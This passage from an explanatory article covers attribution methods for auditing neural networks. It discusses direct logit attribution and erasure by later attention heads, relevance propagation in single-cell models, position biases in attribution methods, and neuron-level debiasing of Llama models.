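These tests evaluate one input at a time, so they can't measure a benefit that conservation has for population audits. Suppose two prompts each produce an output of 1, but a method that violates conservation returns scores that total 3 for the first and 0 for the second. The average then describes only the first prompt. When every input's scores add up to its output, each input counts in proportion to its output, and the averages are in known units.

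### Direct logit attribution

An auditor may want to credit parts of the network instead of words in the prompt. Direct logit attribution does this with an exact sum and no integrals. A logit is the raw score that a language model gives to a candidate for the next token, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Each component of a transformer, such as an attention head, adds a vector to a running total called the residual stream, and the model reads the logits off the final total with a linear map. If component k adds the vector cₖ, and w is the readout direction for a token, then

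$$\text{logit} = w \cdot (c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_m) = \sum_{k=0}^{m} w \cdot c_k$$

Here c₀ is the embedding, and each term is one component's contribution. The final normalisation layer rescales the total, so analysts hold its scale fixed. They also leave out any constant in the readout. Subtracting one token's logit from another's gives a similar sum for the model's preference between the two tokens.

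The formula leaves out the fact that later components read the running total as well as adding to it. Suppose that a model chooses between "bottom" and "top", and that it has three components. The writer adds 5 points in favour of "bottom". The eraser reads whatever the writer added and subtracts it. A third component adds 1 point by itself:

| Run | Writer | Eraser | Third component | Preference for "bottom" |
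|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 | −5 | 1 | 1 |
| Without the writer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Without the eraser | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The contributions add up exactly in every row. In the normal run, the writer has the largest positive score, five times the model's total preference, but removing it changes nothing. The third component has the smallest score, even though it produces the preference.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found attention heads in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model, that erase most of an earlier head's output. They measured how much of a head's output b remained in the model's running total a with the ratio a·b/‖b‖². For one first-layer head, the ratio stayed at about 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction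 to the first-layer head's output, and together they typically erased about 91% of it.

To test whether the later heads' erasure depended on the early head, the researchers subtracted the early head's output from the values that the six heads read. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on that output. The direct logit attributions of the early head and the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.70.

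They then wrote four prompts for which the early head seemed to favour the right answer, including one about a cupboard that ends just before the word "bottom". When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text from 300 samples, its credit for the answer stayed about the same, although the input no longer contained any information about cupboards. Other heads with high scores lost most of their credit when their input was replaced, as expected if they were using the prompt.

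Janiak and colleagues recommend testing many prompts with different correct answers, because averaging can then cancel the spurious credit. This works only if the answers vary, and an auditor studying gender bias might compare "he" with "she" in every prompt. A head whose credit doesn't depend on the prompt would then get the same score each time, so averaging wouldn't reduce it. Averaging absolute scores would preserve the credit even if the answers varied. The study covers one head in one small model, so it doesn't show how common erasure is, but it does show that erasure can occur even when the sum is exact.

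The head may also have been useful if later components used its output before it was erased. Direct logit attribution misses that indirect effect, so Janiak and colleagues also recommend activation patching, which replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input.

### An audit of single-cell models

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, used averaged relevance to audit models that learn from gene activity in single cells. Their data covered 61,350 blood cells from 106 donors and 61,250 brain-cell nuclei from 623 donors. They left the pretrained networks unchanged, fitted a linear classifier to predict each cell's type, and propagated relevance from the classifier's prediction back to the genes. They ran the tests on a held-out 15% of the cells.

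Biologists recognise cell types by marker genes, so the researchers checked whether the genes with the highest relevance were known markers. They ranked each cell's genes by relevance and calculated the proportion of markers among the genes down to each marker's rank. The mean of these proportions is the cell's average precision. If a cell's two markers rank first and fourth, the proportions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. The researchers then averaged over cells, so a cell with large relevance scores counts no more than one with small scores.

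A model might simply favour the most active genes, so the researchers compared relevance with a ranking by expression, the measured activity of each gene. Relevance recovered the markers much better. When the models classified 22 subtypes of blood cell, recovery was also better for correct predictions than for wrong ones, which suggests that an auditor could use it to spot doubtful predictions. Good recovery is partly to be expected, though, because the researchers chose the markers partly by how well each gene separated the cell types in the same data, and any accurate classifier has to use genes that do that.

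In the audit, relevance was also concentrated early in the input. Some of the models process a cell as a list of gene names, ordered from most to least expressed, much as a language model processes a sentence. The researchers divided the 200 most active genes into ten groups of 20 and found that relevance fell steadily from the first group to the last. The models may have learned that active genes are informative, or they may give more weight to early positions whatever the gene. Both explanations predict the same averages, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues don't claim to have separated them.

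They chose relevance propagation after comparing methods on three of the models. Their test removes genes in order of score, and a random ranking scores about 0. On one model, integrated gradients scored 1.16, close to the best result of 1.28. On another it scored −1.58, well below random, while relevance propagation scored 5.14. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness on both models, apart from numerical error.

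The second part of the audit concerns a model that predicts how a cell responds to a change in one gene's activity. Nobody knows the full network of gene regulation in real cells, so the researchers simulated one with 128 genes, each regulated by ten others. They tested whether relevance identified the genes that the changed gene regulates directly.

Relevance for the changed gene's input did modestly better than 999 randomly rewired networks in which each gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing links, but it didn't recover whether an effect was positive or negative. Relevance for the input that marks which gene was changed did better, but it was about as informative as the model's predicted change in expression, which is available without attribution.

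The researchers then imitated an auditor with limited knowledge, who knows only which of the six most strongly responding genes are direct targets. They compared the relevance scores with three kinds of random control:

| Control | Did relevance do better? |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen target genes | Yes |
| Targets of a different changed gene | Yes |
| Rewired networks with the same number of links per gene | Not significantly |

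The third row supports only the claim that relevance picks out genes with a strong response, whether or not the changed gene regulates them directly. An auditor who read only the first two rows would make the stronger claim that the model had learned which genes regulate which.

Relevance was more useful for flagging poor predictions. The model's predictions for a gene change tended to be better when a larger share of relevance went to the input naming that gene, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was still 0.67 after the researchers adjusted for properties of the predictions.

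### Preferences that averaging keeps

Early positions can also get high scores because the attribution method is biased towards them. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) tested for such biases with tasks that no model can learn. The researchers generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas in random order, and gave each sequence a random label. They trained two small language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on 8,000 sequences, using ten random starting points for the training. As expected, the models performed at about chance level.

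Six attribution methods then explained the models' answers for 1,000 new sequences. No token or position carries information about the label, so over many sequences each should rank first about equally often. The table gives the distance from an even spread for the full stops and commas, where 0 is perfectly even and 1 is the maximum:

| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token, BERT | Token, ModernBERT |
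|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

On ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first position, while integrated gradients was more even across positions but gave more attribution to full stops than to commas. Part of each bias may come from the model, since a network that has learned nothing useful can still respond to position. But all the methods were applied to the same networks, so the differences between them must come from the methods. Two standard measures of faithfulness were close to zero for every method and did not reveal that the plain gradient was the most biased.

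A consistent preference survives averaging, like the error from a shared set of reference cases. Suppose that a method overstates the first token's contribution by 0.2 points on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Over 1,000 prompts the standard error of the mean falls to about 0.03, but the 0.2 remains. More prompts would give the auditor a narrower interval around the wrong figure. A correct sum wouldn't reveal the error, because opposite errors in the other tokens' scores would cancel it. (Kamp and colleagues counted which token ranked first and didn't average the scores, so their results don't give the size of such an error in points.)

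Averaging can help if the auditor varies whatever biases the attributions, such as a sentence's position. In a second experiment, Kamp and colleagues trained the models to detect statements about causes, a task they learned almost perfectly. Each input contained three sentences, and the data included all six orders of every three. BERT's top-ranked token fell somewhat too often in the last sentence. Because each sentence appears equally often in each place, an average over the six orders would give all three the same advantage. Auditors can't do this with the single-cell models that read ordered lists, because the most active genes always come first. Kamp and colleagues didn't test relevance propagation, so whether it has the same biases is an open question.

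### Testing averaged scores by intervention

A more direct test is to change the part of the model or input that the scores single out and observe the output. Ali and colleagues didn't do this when they used their repaired scores to look for gender bias in DistilBERT, a small language model that classifies film reviews. They collected the relevance scores of people's names and found no consistent difference between men's and women's. Common Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed reviews most strongly towards a positive rating, while "chan" and "castro" were among the names that pushed most strongly towards a negative one. Ali and colleagues preferred attribution to inserting names into template sentences because templates may be unlike anything in the training data. That concern is fair, but swapping names within real reviews would have stayed closer to the data and shown whether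 the ratings changed.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the scores in their simulation. Removing the input that specifies the changed gene reduced the correlation between predicted and actual responses from 0.51 to 0.04. The relevance of that input also agreed well with how much each output changed (rank correlation 0.81). Masking individual genes did not support the gene-level scores, because the resulting changes identified direct targets little better than the rewired networks did.

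Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Directional Bias Attribution*, used averaged scores to choose an intervention. They wanted to find the neurons in a language model's last layer that contribute most to social stereotypes. They first selected words that tilt the model's guesses about people, such as "nurturing" for gender, and put them into template sentences. A model that is nearly certain of the person's gender after reading one adjective has low entropy H, meaning little uncertainty, so they measured bias as 1/H. Their forward score for a neuron with activation h̄ⱼ is

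$$\bar h_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial h_j}\left[\frac{1}{H(\alpha \bar h_j)}\right] d\alpha = \frac{1}{H(\bar h_j)} - \frac{1}{H(0)}$$

The formula changes one neuron at a time, so the integral equals the drop in bias from setting that neuron to zero. An analyst could get the same number by zeroing the neuron and recalculating the output. The scores need not add up to any particular total across neurons, and their usefulness here doesn't depend on completeness.

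Lin and colleagues average the scores over all the sentences, select the neurons with the highest averages and fix their activations at a constant. A few sentences can dominate this average because 1/H, where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the groups, grows as the model becomes more certain. With two groups and entropy in bits, 1/H is 1 when the model gives each group a probability of 50% and about 12 when it gives one group 99%. A second, backward score measures how much the model's choice of descriptive words differs between groups.

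They then tested the modified models on separate benchmarks. For Llama 3.1, the results were:

| Test | Unmodified | Forward scores | Backward scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped completions about gender (50% is even) | 77.3% | 68.8% | 69.8% |
| Preference for meaningful over irrelevant completions | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Correct answers when the text leaves the answer open | 54.5% | 66.5% | 74.5% |
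| Correct answers when the text gives the answer | 91.2% | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| Gap between stereotyped and other pronoun choices | 25.3 points | 5.1 points | 1.0 point |

Changing neurons at random might also have reduced the bias, so the researchers repeated the completion test with 50 random selections of the same size. Changing the neurons selected by forward scores brought the model's choices closer to an even split than changing random ones did. It also better preserved the model's preference for meaningful completions in three of four subject areas, and did slightly worse in the fourth. This is good evidence that the averages identified neurons that matter for these outputs. It is little help in finding where the stereotypes arise, because the last layer only turns the network's finished calculation into words.

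A fall in measured bias isn't sufficient evidence that a debiasing method works, since a model that answers at random shows no preference for any group. On the smaller Llama 3.2, an earlier neuron-level method cut stereotyped completions about gender from 82.4% to 44.7%, but the model's preference for meaningful completions also fell, from 97.7% to 66.4%.
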